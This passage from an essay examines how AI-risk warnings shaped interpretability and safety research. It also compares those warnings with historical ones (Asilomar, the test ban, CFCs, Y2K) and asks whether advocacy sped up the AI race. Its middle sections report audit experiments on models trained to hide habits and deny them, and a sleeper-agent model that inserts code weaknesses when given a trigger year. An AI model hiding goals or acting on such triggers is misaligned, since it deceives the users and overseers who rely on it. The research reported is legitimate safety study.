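Most of that field has a different aim from Olah's, however. For example, a customer refused a loan by a bank wants to know whether income or an old debt was responsible. Popular explanation tools estimate how much each piece of information about the customer affected the result, often without examining the network. The bank's regulator doesn't require anyone to reverse-engineer an attention head. DARPA's programme also ended in 2021, so it can't easily explain why interest grew so much afterwards.

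The sceptic on the Forum was right that makers of language models have a commercial reason to look inside them. But in Mosbach and colleagues' survey, 31 per cent of respondents thought interpretability was not important for engineering large language models, the highest figure for any of the five subjects in the survey. If engineers are this doubtful, customers' dislike of opaque models seems unlikely to have been enough on its own to produce teams like Anthropic's.

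### The growth of language models

The release of ChatGPT is harder to rule out as an explanation for the field's growth. Interpretability researchers study whatever models matter at the time, and after 2022 those were language models. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, examined 80,814 papers from five leading conferences. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had language models among their main topics. The count rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025.

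Research topics can also grow quickly without a campaign. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, featured in about 128 papers in 2022 and 1,696 in 2024. Researchers took them up because they worked well, though no one had published an open letter calling for their study. Research on how language models work would surely have grown to some extent in the same way, since many more people were using the models and wanted to know why they failed.

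### Counting safety papers

The most detailed count of AI safety research comes from critics of the field. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), co-written by Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, covers 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences are about machine learning or NLP, and three are about AI ethics. The number of safety papers rose from 34 (0.5 per cent of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4 per cent) in 2025, while the share of ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent. Of the 2,182 safety papers from the six years, 761 were mainly about interpretability, more than any other topic.

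Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract. In the first stage, it put each paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. They instructed it to label doubtful cases as ethics or safety so that the next stage could check them. This left 8,374 papers. In the second stage, a related model rated how central ethics or safety was to each paper and removed those that mentioned either only in passing, which left 6,408.

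A different company's model repeated both stages on samples of the papers. Silva and Oduro report how often the two agreed, and also Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the models agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. On whether to keep a paper in the first stage, they agreed 98 per cent of the time and kappa was 0.89. On whether ethics or safety was central enough to count, they agreed 85 per cent of the time. But most papers passed this test, so two models passing papers at random at the same rates would still have agreed about 72 per cent of the time. Kappa was therefore only (0.85 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72), or roughly 0.46.

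Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this second judgement is their weakest. One of them read the 34 sampled papers where the models had disagreed about it and sided with the original model on 29. The exact number of safety papers is uncertain, but errors of this kind could hardly produce a 38-fold increase if the true number had stayed flat. The looser count from the first stage rises in the same way.

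A bigger problem is that Silva and Oduro count any interpretability research that gives general insight into how models work as safety research, whatever its purpose. The 761 papers could include one on how a model represents plural nouns, written by an NLP researcher who has never thought about extinction. We therefore can't tell from the count how many of these papers exist because of the warnings.

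Research on understanding and monitoring models fell from 56 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 33 per cent in 2025, but the field grew so much that this works out at about 19 papers in the first year and 417 in the last. As a share of all conference papers, it rose more than sevenfold, from about 0.3 to 2.1 per cent. These figures omit much of the earliest mechanistic research, which researchers posted online instead of submitting to conferences, so part of the increase reflects their later decision to submit to conferences.

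### The jump between 2023 and 2024

Safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, or from 1.5 to 4 per cent of the total. Silva and Oduro note that this fits accounts in which safety research became institutionally important in 2023. The increase is equally consistent with researchers responding to ChatGPT. A research project usually takes several months and reviewing takes several more, so someone who started work on language models in early 2023 because of ChatGPT would often have published in 2024, as would someone who started that spring because of the pause letter or the extinction statement.

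The topics of the new papers are more informative than their dates about why they were written. Work on attacking models, defending them and controlling what they can do rose from 18 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 60 per cent in 2025. A company with a popular chatbot needs this research because users will try to make the chatbot say harmful or offensive things. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about scheming, biological weapons, tests for dangerous capabilities, or methods for controlling an untrustworthy model. Researchers responding directly to warnings of catastrophe would probably have written more papers on these subjects. Some researchers did write about them, but published their work on company websites or forums.

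The growth of language model research doesn't fully explain the growth of safety research, either. Khanbayov and Kurban counted roughly four times as many papers on language models in 2025 as in 2023, while Silva and Oduro counted eight times as many safety papers. The two studies cover different sets of conferences, and safety research may have needed longer to catch up. But researchers who worked on language models became more likely to study safety than they were in 2023, and the warnings are a reasonable candidate for the cause, along with the jobs and grants that came with them.

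### Did safety research displace ethics research?

Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety has overshadowed research on the harms AI does now, particularly to Black people. Their figures support part of this. Safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213. Of the safety papers, 11 per cent mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

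Displacement is a stronger claim, because it means there would have been more ethics research if safety research had grown less. One would not expect ethics to keep a steady share of a growing total if safety had displaced it. The conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, while the number of ethics papers almost quadrupled and the number focused on race rose from 17 to 69. Safety seems to have gained its larger share mostly from the rest of machine learning.

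One possible sign of displacement appeared in 2025, when ethics fell to 4.2 per cent of papers at the machine learning and NLP conferences, where nearly all safety papers appear. Silva and Oduro's totals imply that the share had risen from about 3 per cent in 2020–22 to about 5 per cent in 2023–24, so ethics research had until then grown there alongside safety. The number of ethics papers still rose, from an average of about 620 a year in 2023–24 to 836 in 2025. If the share keeps falling while safety grows, the case for displacement will be stronger. A single year's fall could also reflect other pressures, such as the attacks Silva and Oduro mention on research associated with diversity, equity and inclusion.

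The definition of safety also affects whether safety or ethics appears to be the larger field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition that included work on making ordinary models more reliable. They counted 2,874 papers purely about safety and 2,959 purely about ethics for 2020–25. Under Silva and Oduro's narrower definition, ethics has nearly twice as many papers as safety over the same period. Silva and Oduro classed only 27 per cent of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers as safety.

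Roytburg and Miller also found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. If the two fields draw on different people, those who join safety would not usually have worked in ethics otherwise. But the fields are less separate than that figure suggests, since about half of the authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both. Students choosing a subject could also have entered either field, and counts of published papers can't show what they would have chosen if safety had offered fewer grants and jobs.

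### The field without the warnings

Interpretability research would exist without AI risk advocacy. NLP researchers had a workshop and a conference track on it by 2020, and Mosbach and colleagues counted 90 papers in that track at the two main NLP conferences in 2020 and 160 in 2023. The conferences grew by about 39 per cent in the same period, so interpretability's share of papers rose by more than a quarter. NLP researchers with no interest in extinction risk wrote many of those papers. Without the advocacy, mechanistic interpretability probably would not exist as a separate community with its own name, forums and training programme, but most of its methods would exist, because other people had already invented early versions of them.

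The advocates very likely made the research happen sooner. They attracted recruits and money before ChatGPT, when few companies saw much use for the work, so a trained group was ready when language models became important. The time saved is a matter of judgement, but two or three years seems more plausible than ten. Sparse coding of language had been around since 2018, and the success of chatbots would eventually have given large companies a reason to try it on bigger models. NLP researchers published activation patching in 2020, and the newcomers contributed little to it beyond making it popular.

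The newcomers' influence on what the field studies is easier to see. NLP researchers had concentrated on grammar and meaning, and their colleagues found interpretability most useful for work on bias and reasoning. The newcomers asked whether a model might be hiding a goal, pretending to be safe or recognising that someone was testing it. These questions came from the literature on AI risk, and a bank that wanted to explain its loan decisions would have had little reason to fund research on them. Without the newcomers, the field would probably not have run an experiment like Anthropic's 2025 search for a hidden objective until some time later.

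This also means the extra research could shrink if interest in it fades. Saphra and Wiegreffe foresaw in 2024 that people worried about catastrophe might lose faith in interpretability, and that the field would then lose some of its researchers and funding. They expected other researchers to continue out of curiosity.

### Is the extra research useful?

If interpretability tools don't make AI safer, developing them a few years earlier was of little benefit. Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment couldn't establish whether they do, because it did not test interpretability alone. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test that compared the tools separately.

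Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations about AI safety. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then questioned each version and made ten guesses about its habit, succeeding if any guess was right. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. They tested each combination of model and tool 16 times.

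| The investigator's extra tool | Looks inside the model? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | No | 35.5% |
| A helper that gives the model passages of raw text to continue | No | 58.0% |
| A helper that gets the model to write the user's side of a conversation | No | 53.2% |
| A helper that writes the start of the model's answers | No | 51.6% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

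The three best tools only examined what the model wrote. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, but on the models most strongly trained against confessing, the investigator did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. The honesty tool was especially bad because it led models to admit to faults they didn't have, which the investigator then wasted time on.

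Sparse autoencoders gave little help overall, but they had some successes, including with a model that was quietly biased against AI regulation. The investigator discovered this bias in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, because the autoencoder revealed activity connected with government and regulation. The investigator discovered it in 15 of 16 attempts with two of the tools that only generated prompts.

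These results are more persuasive because several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which has invested heavily in interpretability, and had little reason to want them. But the experiment gave the tools to a small model that often used them badly or not at all, and a stronger investigator might get more out of them. The researchers also planted the habits deliberately. A fault that arose during ordinary training might leave different traces or be harder to bring out by asking questions.

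An experiment with "sleeper agents" gave a more encouraging result. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the habit, but a simple probe of the model's internal activity could detect when it was active. Barez and colleagues report a score above 99 per cent, which means that, given one active and one inactive case, the probe would almost always identify the active one. This is the kind of warning the advocates hoped for. NLP researchers were already using probing before most of the newcomers arrived.

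Other results have not held up as well. Barez and colleagues describe a series of attempts to explain how small networks learn a type of algebra. One team published an explanation in 2023, a second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and a third team showed in 2025 that both teams had missed something. Since careful researchers can misread even a small network, a company should be cautious about declaring a much larger one safe because nobody found a "deception circuit" in it.

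As of November 2026, Barez and colleagues consider the assumption that understanding models makes them safer "largely untested". They think researchers will still need to look inside models in the near future to diagnose failures that external testing misses. They also worry about the computing time required. Preparing one of the more detailed tools for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours on specialised chips, and the leading models are far larger.

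They advise investors to estimate how much another large investment in interpretability would improve safety, and to compare that with what the same money would achieve elsewhere. In AuditBench, using a second language model to write better questions was cheap and helped the investigator more than any of the tools for looking inside the audited model.

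## Earlier scientific warnings and what they changed

Nobody knows yet whether interpretability research or AI regulation will prevent a disaster. Older warnings are easier to judge, because historians have had decades to compare what scientists feared with what happened and to read the files of the officials who responded. But historians still argue about how much difference the best-known warnings made.

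### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a monkey virus that could cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into living bacteria but dropped the experiment after another scientist raised concerns. A year later Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to combine DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg published a letter asking scientists to stop some of these experiments until they understood the risks.

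*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, reports that everyone complied with the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. In February 1975, scientists from around the world met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on these rules and made compliance with them a condition of its funding. Companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

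The accidents the scientists feared turned out to be very unlikely, but people can reasonably take precautions against a disaster they think improbable. Grace found that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter and soon changed his mind. The rules improved laboratory safety in general, because the field had attracted newcomers with little training in handling microbes.

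It is unclear whether the rules would have been enough if the danger had been real. Grace imagines a laboratory where a dangerous organism escapes about once a month, and precautions halve that risk. If the organism causes stomach aches, the precautions prevent half of them, but if it can destroy civilisation, they only delay that destruction by about a month.

Lobbying and a feud in the House may explain the lack of a federal law better than the scientists' self-regulation, which many people also credit with forestalling stricter legislation. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) describes how close a federal law came to passing. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, which the governor vetoed in 1977 after furious lobbying by biologists. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill for a national commission died in a House committee, partly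 because the committee's chair and the chair of the subcommittee working on it disliked each other. Legislators might also never have considered a law if the scientists had not voiced their worries.

Without the warning, there would very likely have been no pause and no guidelines. There had been no accident, and few people outside biology had heard of the technique, so it is hard to see what else would have prompted either. The essay reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society calls the meeting "near-mythic" and argues that its legacy is the model of scientists governing themselves rather than any particular rule. The case is good evidence that scientists can agree on rules and follow them, but not that such rules can contain a serious danger.

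### Nuclear weapons

In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb about 1,000 times as powerful as the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and protests against nuclear testing grew around the world. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union and the United States resumed in 1961. In August 1963 all three signed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground.

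Wittner (2013), in *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, gives protesters much of the credit for the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty. His best evidence comes from officials. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, attributed the treaty to "persistent pressure" from movements and influential leaders. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, agreed that world opinion was the main cause. Kennedy's science adviser named the campaigns he thought responsible. Norman Cousins, who co-chaired one of them, carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and helped write the speech in which Kennedy announced new talks.

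These officials had less reason to exaggerate the protesters' influence than the protesters did. Wittner had campaigned against nuclear weapons himself, but *Peace through Protest?* (Bone, 2014) reports that he began his research believing the campaigns had failed and changed his mind after reading government records. A reviewer in *New Politics* accepts that public opinion mattered but thinks Wittner sometimes overstates the movement's successes.

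The main rival explanation for the treaty is strategic interest. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) introduces a collection of declassified American documents on the negotiations. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and wanted a treaty that would put pressure on China to stop developing them. Soviet leaders worried about a West German bomb. Both governments would have had these fears without any protests. The documents also show concern about world opinion, so either motive alone may have been enough to produce the treaty.

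The treaty's content is only weak evidence of the protesters' influence. The negotiators left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections, which would have been an obstacle whatever their reasons for negotiating. The ban does fit concern about fallout better than concern about the spread of nuclear weapons, because banning tests in the air removes most of the fallout but still lets a country develop a bomb by testing underground. Some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that such a treaty would stop new countries from getting the bomb. Burr and Montford point out that underground tests then became routine and the arms race continued.

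*Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf, 2018) summarises the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf's comparison of several waves of American protest. He found that protest could put arms control on the government's agenda, and that campaigners could later help a president get a treaty through the Senate, but that they had little influence on the details in between. President Eisenhower, for example, preferred other proposals until protests made a test ban the priority. The nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, in which Knopf took part, wanted both superpowers to stop building up their arsenals. It never got its freeze, but it pushed President Reagan into talks sooner than he had planned.

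AI risk advocates seem to have had nearly the opposite experience from the freeze movement. Their clearest effects are on the details of laws, such as the European duties for models with systemic risk and the definitions in California's SB 53. This may be because many of them worked as advisers and helped draft laws, whereas the freeze movement relied mainly on public pressure.

The scientists who met at the Pugwash conferences are a closer parallel. From 1957 the conferences brought together American and Soviet scientists who otherwise had almost no chance to discuss nuclear policy. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that they helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. American scientists thought these defences dangerous because the other side would build more missiles to overwhelm them. The Americans persuaded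 Soviet scientists of this, and the Soviet scientists had access to Soviet leaders.

Martin (2022), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, checks each step of this argument. The evidence that Soviet scientists changed their minds is strong. The head of their delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, after further meetings with Americans. The evidence that they then persuaded their leaders is weaker, because Soviet policy was secret and few records of the advice survive. The leaders used the Americans' argument in negotiations, but perhaps only because they knew the Americans would like it.

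After a careful study of one of the best-documented examples, Martin thinks two explanations are about equally likely. Soviet leaders may already have decided that the defences would never work, in which case they lost little by giving them up and the scientists' advice was unnecessary. Or they may still have had hopes for the technology, in which case the advice was probably crucial.

### The ozone layer

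In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and air conditioners, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The chairman of DuPont, the largest producer, called the idea "a science fiction tale", but within a few years the United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden moved to phase CFCs out of aerosols.

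Nobody had yet seen a hole in the ozone layer, so these early measures are good evidence that a warning based on theory can change the law. But aerosols were the easy part, because spray cans can work with other gases or a pump. Progress then stopped for about ten years. The Oxford Scientist blames the industry, which was worth $8 billion and employed 200,000 people, for campaigning to cast doubt on the science.

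In 1985 governments signed a convention that provided for research and monitoring but set no limits on CFCs. The same year, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1987, 46 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which set limits. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* credits the discovery with spurring them to agree. This is a reasonable conclusion because much the same governments had been unwilling to accept limits in 1985, although they had also had two more years to negotiate.

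Without the 1974 warning, scientists would still have found the ozone hole, but they might have needed years to work out its cause. The warning gave them a possible cause to investigate, and the discovery of the hole then gave politicians a reason to act. The campaign and the shock play similar roles in the invented case about AI regulation.

Another popular but disputed explanation is that the treaty was easy because industry already had a substitute for CFCs. Ted Parson, who wrote a history of the negotiations, calls this "simply wrong" in a comment reproduced in *Lost in ozone again* (2011), and says the crucial advances came after governments had decided to halve CFC use. The policy researcher Roger Pielke Jr. disagrees. DuPont's behaviour gives Parson some support. According to BBVA OpenMind, its president was still telling the US Senate in 1988 that the science didn't justify dramatic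 cuts, and a company with a replacement ready to sell would have had less reason to resist.

Dialogue Earth is sceptical of the story in which scientists became certain, the public demanded action, governments signed a treaty and industry then invented substitutes. It finds little historical support for any of these steps. The result is not in dispute. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) reports that the Montreal Protocol has ended 99 per cent of the production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The 1974 warning probably brought this forward by years, even if it needed the discovery of the ozone hole to succeed.

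### The year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. In the late 1990s, experts warned that computers would fail worldwide on 1 January 2000. The fault was real, and Thomas (2017) lists five separate date problems that programmers had to consider. Estimates of the repair cost range from about $300 billion, in The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, to $500 billion.

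The higher estimate comes from *The Y2K scare* (2005) by Quiggin, an Australian economist who thinks most of the money was wasted. Quiggin compares the English-speaking countries, which spent heavily, with those that did much less. Italy's official committee first met in February 1999 and concentrated on critical systems. Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, but neither country had any serious trouble.

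This surprised even the people in charge of repairs. Maggie Parent, who represented the bank Morgan Stanley in an international group working on the problem, said that "we expected there to be some significant blowouts", according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*.

One main defense of the repairs is that the countries that did little to fix the Y2K bug depended less on computers. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued this about Russia and Eastern Europe. Quiggin accepts the argument for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that countries with older computers should have had more trouble, because the bug was most common in old programs.

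The other answer is that latecomers benefited from the big spenders' work. *Y2K successful practice for AI alignment* attributes this view to Martyn Thomas, a computer scientist. If an American company corrected its software, for instance, its Italian customers could install the new version. Quiggin replies that the experts had insisted on checking huge numbers of individual devices, which nobody could do from abroad. He also asks why Australia didn't wait and copy everyone else. That is a fair question for one country, but if Thomas is right, some countries had to take the warning seriously for the others to benefit.

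Quiggin argues that governments could have known better before 1 January 2000. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35 per cent of failures would happen during 1999, partly because many organisations' financial year 2000 began then. That implied nearly two later failures for each one in 1999. Nobody reported a critical system failure in 1999, so his best forecast for 2000 was also none. He thinks most organisations should have fixed faults as they appeared. He had made the same argument in 1999, so he had a reputation to defend, but he had also risked being wrong in public.

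Quiggin is probably right that many of the repairs were unnecessary, but it is less certain that most of them were. Rankin mentions in *Rankin On Thursday* that The Gambia did have major problems on the night.

### Why a successful warning destroys its own evidence

A quiet New Year's Day in Britain or the United States was almost no evidence of whether the danger had been real, because people who believed the warnings and people who doubted them both expected it. Suppose the repairs had a 90 per cent chance of preventing serious failures if the danger was real, and there was a 99 per cent chance of a quiet day if it was not. The likelihood ratio is then 90/99, or about 0.91, so by Bayes' rule someone who had put the chance of real danger at 50 per cent should lower it only to 48 per cent.

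Italy is more informative because it did so little. If a real danger would have left Italy with only a 10 per cent chance of a quiet day, the ratio is 10/99, and the same person's estimate that the danger was real falls from 50 to 9 per cent. But if Italy benefited from other countries' repairs, its chance of a quiet day might have been 50 per cent even with a real danger, and the estimate falls only to 34 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument is mostly about how much Italy gained from those repairs.

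The same problem affected decisions beforehand. Quiggin points out that managers who paid for unnecessary repairs could always say the repairs had worked, while those who refused would have got little credit if right and a great deal of blame if wrong.

Success can also weaken a movement. Bone quotes Wittner, who called the campaign against nuclear weapons after 1963 "a victim of its own success" because many supporters thought the test ban had made the world safe.

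If frontier AI never causes a catastrophe, advocates will be able to credit the safeguards and sceptics will be able to say that there was no danger. There may not even be a less prepared country to use as a comparison, as Italy was for the Y2K bug, because a model that escaped from a careless company could do damage in every country, and a careful company's precautions protect its users everywhere. Better evidence would come from smaller failures, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and from dangerous behaviour that testers find before a model's release. The effect of the ozone warning was easier to judge because the damage had already begun, so scientists could measure the hole before the treaty and watch it stop growing afterwards.

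### Genetically modified crops

In the late 1990s campaigners across Europe protested against genetically modified (GM) crops, and for several years the European Union approved no new ones. Harrison (2023) estimates in *Efficacy of AI Activism* that the protests raised the chance of this moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. European farmers still grow very little GM food. *Go Mobilize*, a longer study of the same protests, presents them as a possible model for AI campaigners, because powerful companies expected large profits from GM crops, as they do from AI.

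Harrison asked whether protest can restrain a technology, not whether it should. Supporters of GM crops say the restrictions reduced harvests, increased pesticide use and discouraged African governments from adopting the crops. Opponents think Europe lost little and gave its consumers a choice. If the supporters are right, the campaigners' large counterfactual impact was mostly harmful.

### Which conditions hold for AI

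People who compare these cases often suggest that a warning works best when the harm is measurable, a cheap substitute exists, experts agree and few producers need persuading.

| Case | Measurable harm | Cheap substitute | Expert agreement | Few producers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | No | Yes, safer laboratory methods | Broad, with some prominent dissenters | Yes, mostly specialist laboratories |
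| Nuclear tests | Yes, fallout | Partly, since underground tests cost more | No | Yes, three governments at first |
| CFCs | Yes, from 1985 | At first only for aerosols | Grew over time | Yes, large chemical companies |
| Year 2000 problem | Partly, through testing | No, repairs were expensive | On the fault, but not on how serious it was | No, millions of computer owners |
| Frontier AI | Partly | No | No | Yes, a handful of companies |

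None of the four conditions was present in every case, so none was essential. The year 2000 problem met hardly any of them, yet it prompted the most expensive response. It had a fixed deadline, which AI lacks, and organisations were protecting their own computers.

AI best meets the condition on the number of producers. Harm from some dangers, such as hacking, can be measured, but harm from loss of control is much harder to measure. Experts agree more than they did in 2015, when Grace observed that AI researchers seldom led the work on AI risk. Hinton and Bengio have since become two of the best-known advocates of that work, but other researchers still think the danger is remote or imaginary. The lack of a substitute is probably the biggest obstacle, since a company that gives up its most capable model has nothing equally good to sell.

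In all four cases, people could keep doing roughly what they wanted in a safer way. Biologists kept combining DNA, the superpowers kept testing bombs, and people kept using refrigerators and computers. This suggests that warnings about AI are more likely to lead to testing and disclosure than to a halt, as they have so far.

The 1974 pause is a partial exception, because biologists did stop some experiments completely for several months. But many of the people who asked for that pause would have done the experiments themselves, whereas the executives of the largest AI companies did not sign the 2023 pause letter. The biologists also worked mainly at universities, which Harrison suspects are more sensitive to public pressure than companies. He bases this on two university-run outdoor experiments in cooling the planet that were cancelled after campaigners objected. If he is right, the best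 time to campaign for a pause in AI may have been the 2010s, when the advocates' open letter asked only for more research.

### The bias in choosing famous cases

Historians study Asilomar and the Montreal Protocol because they had consequences. Ignored warnings about dangers that never arrived usually leave little to write about. This makes warnings look more effective than they are. Suppose scientists issue 100 public warnings and 10 change policy. If 8 of those 10 become famous, along with 2 of the 90 failures, then 80 per cent of famous warnings succeeded, compared with 10 per cent of all warnings.

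Selecting only successful warnings also makes it hard to identify the conditions for success. If experts agreed in three of four successful cases, that is weak evidence that agreement helps unless they agreed less often in the failures. Thomas Metzinger's warning to the European Commission's expert group, which had no visible effect before ChatGPT, belongs in the comparison as much as Asilomar does, but few people would think to include it.

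Grace notes that the actions at Asilomar naturally look effective, since she chose them afterwards for being important. Harrison acknowledges that he looked for technologies that people had restrained and where protest might have helped. He spent only two to four hours on each, and had taken part in AI protests himself. His percentages are therefore best read as rough guesses about cases that were likely to favour protest.

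A commenter on Martin's study worried that she had picked Pugwash because it was a success. Martin replied that she wanted to know how much such meetings could achieve at best, not how much they usually achieve. This makes sense for a donor who thinks a few big successes account for most of the value of such work, but it doesn't help the donor estimate how many failures to expect for each success.

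There is also a bias in the other direction, because people may forget a warning that led someone to fix a problem quietly, or remember it as a false alarm. AI risk advocates also tend to choose the ozone layer as an example, while sceptics tend to choose the year 2000 problem.

A fairer test would start with a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew the outcomes, such as every danger a national academy of sciences reported in a given decade. Researchers could then count how many warnings led to new rules, how many of the dangers proved real, and how often governments acted on dangers that no scientist had warned about.

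## Whether warnings sped up the race to build advanced AI

A warning can encourage people to build the thing it warns about. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be able to make an atomic bomb, and the letter helped start the American research that produced one. Critics of AI risk advocacy think something similar has happened with AI. They say that people who feared the technology inspired the founders of the companies now competing to build it, made introductions for them, or funded them. If this made the race start much earlier, the harm may outweigh the good done by the advocates' laws and research.

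### DeepMind's first investor

Shane Legg gave talks about the danger of advanced AI before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. He also took part in LessWrong, an online forum founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued since the early 2000s that a superintelligent machine might kill everyone.

Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book *The Infinity Machine* describes how DeepMind got its first funding. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, Legg took his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superintelligence, and introduced him to Yudkowsky there. Yudkowsky then introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel, who backed the company.

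Legg and Hassabis had already decided to build AI and were looking for investors, so Yudkowsky did not give them the idea. How much his introduction mattered depends on whether anyone else would have funded them. LessWrong's *Book review* of the same book reports that Thiel invested partly because the company was an unfashionable bet, and that by late 2012 he would not invest more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. If he was right that it had become mainstream, another backer might have appeared within a couple of years. But DeepMind stayed short of money until it sold itself to Google in 2014, which suggests that investors were still scarce. The introduction probably let the company get started sooner, and may have kept it from failing.

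The Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis* mentions that Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, so the book relies heavily on Hassabis's memory. That is not a serious problem on this point, because founders like to credit their own vision and Hassabis gains little from a story in which he needed an introduction.

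### Fear of Google and the founding of OpenAI

Google's purchase of DeepMind alarmed Sam Altman and Elon Musk. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects their messages, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it would happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI".

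A month later Altman wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He and Musk had also discussed a public letter on regulation. Altman proposed putting off this warning until their laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed.

Musk was especially afraid of DeepMind, and said in February 2016 that it was causing him "extreme mental stress". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that he worried Hassabis might create a dictatorship based on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Similar fears soon divided OpenAI's founders. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, two of them told Musk in 2017 that his plans could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

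Someone who fears that nobody will be able to control superintelligent AI has a reason not to build it, while someone who fears that one person or company, such as Google, will control it has a reason to build a rival. Much of OpenAI's motive was therefore ordinary mistrust of a powerful company. But Musk would have had less reason to worry about Google's lead if he had not believed that AI could become so powerful, and the people warning about AI risk had done a lot to spread that belief.

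OpenAI had to compete for researchers from the start. On the day it was announced in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers" and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Three weeks later, an acquaintance warned Musk that publishing AI research openly might make the world more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime.

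Altman was in a hurry, but he was already worried about safety, and OpenAI's founders planned some safeguards. In an email that OpenAI later published, he said the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI was not careful enough. By then they had already helped to make language models much stronger. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, writes that Amodei pushed to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly on the grounds that safety researchers needed a model capable of a real conversation about human values. Ngo says Amodei then led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips.

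Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, brought the same approach from OpenAI to DeepMind. Hassabis doubted that a model could learn enough from text without experience of the physical world. Irving argued that people had already put their experience into words. In 2020, he and a colleague started work on DeepMind's first large language model. Mallaby credits Irving's arrival with shifting opinion inside the company toward language models.

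Elon Musk told *The Economist* that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had unintentionally accelerated the race, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

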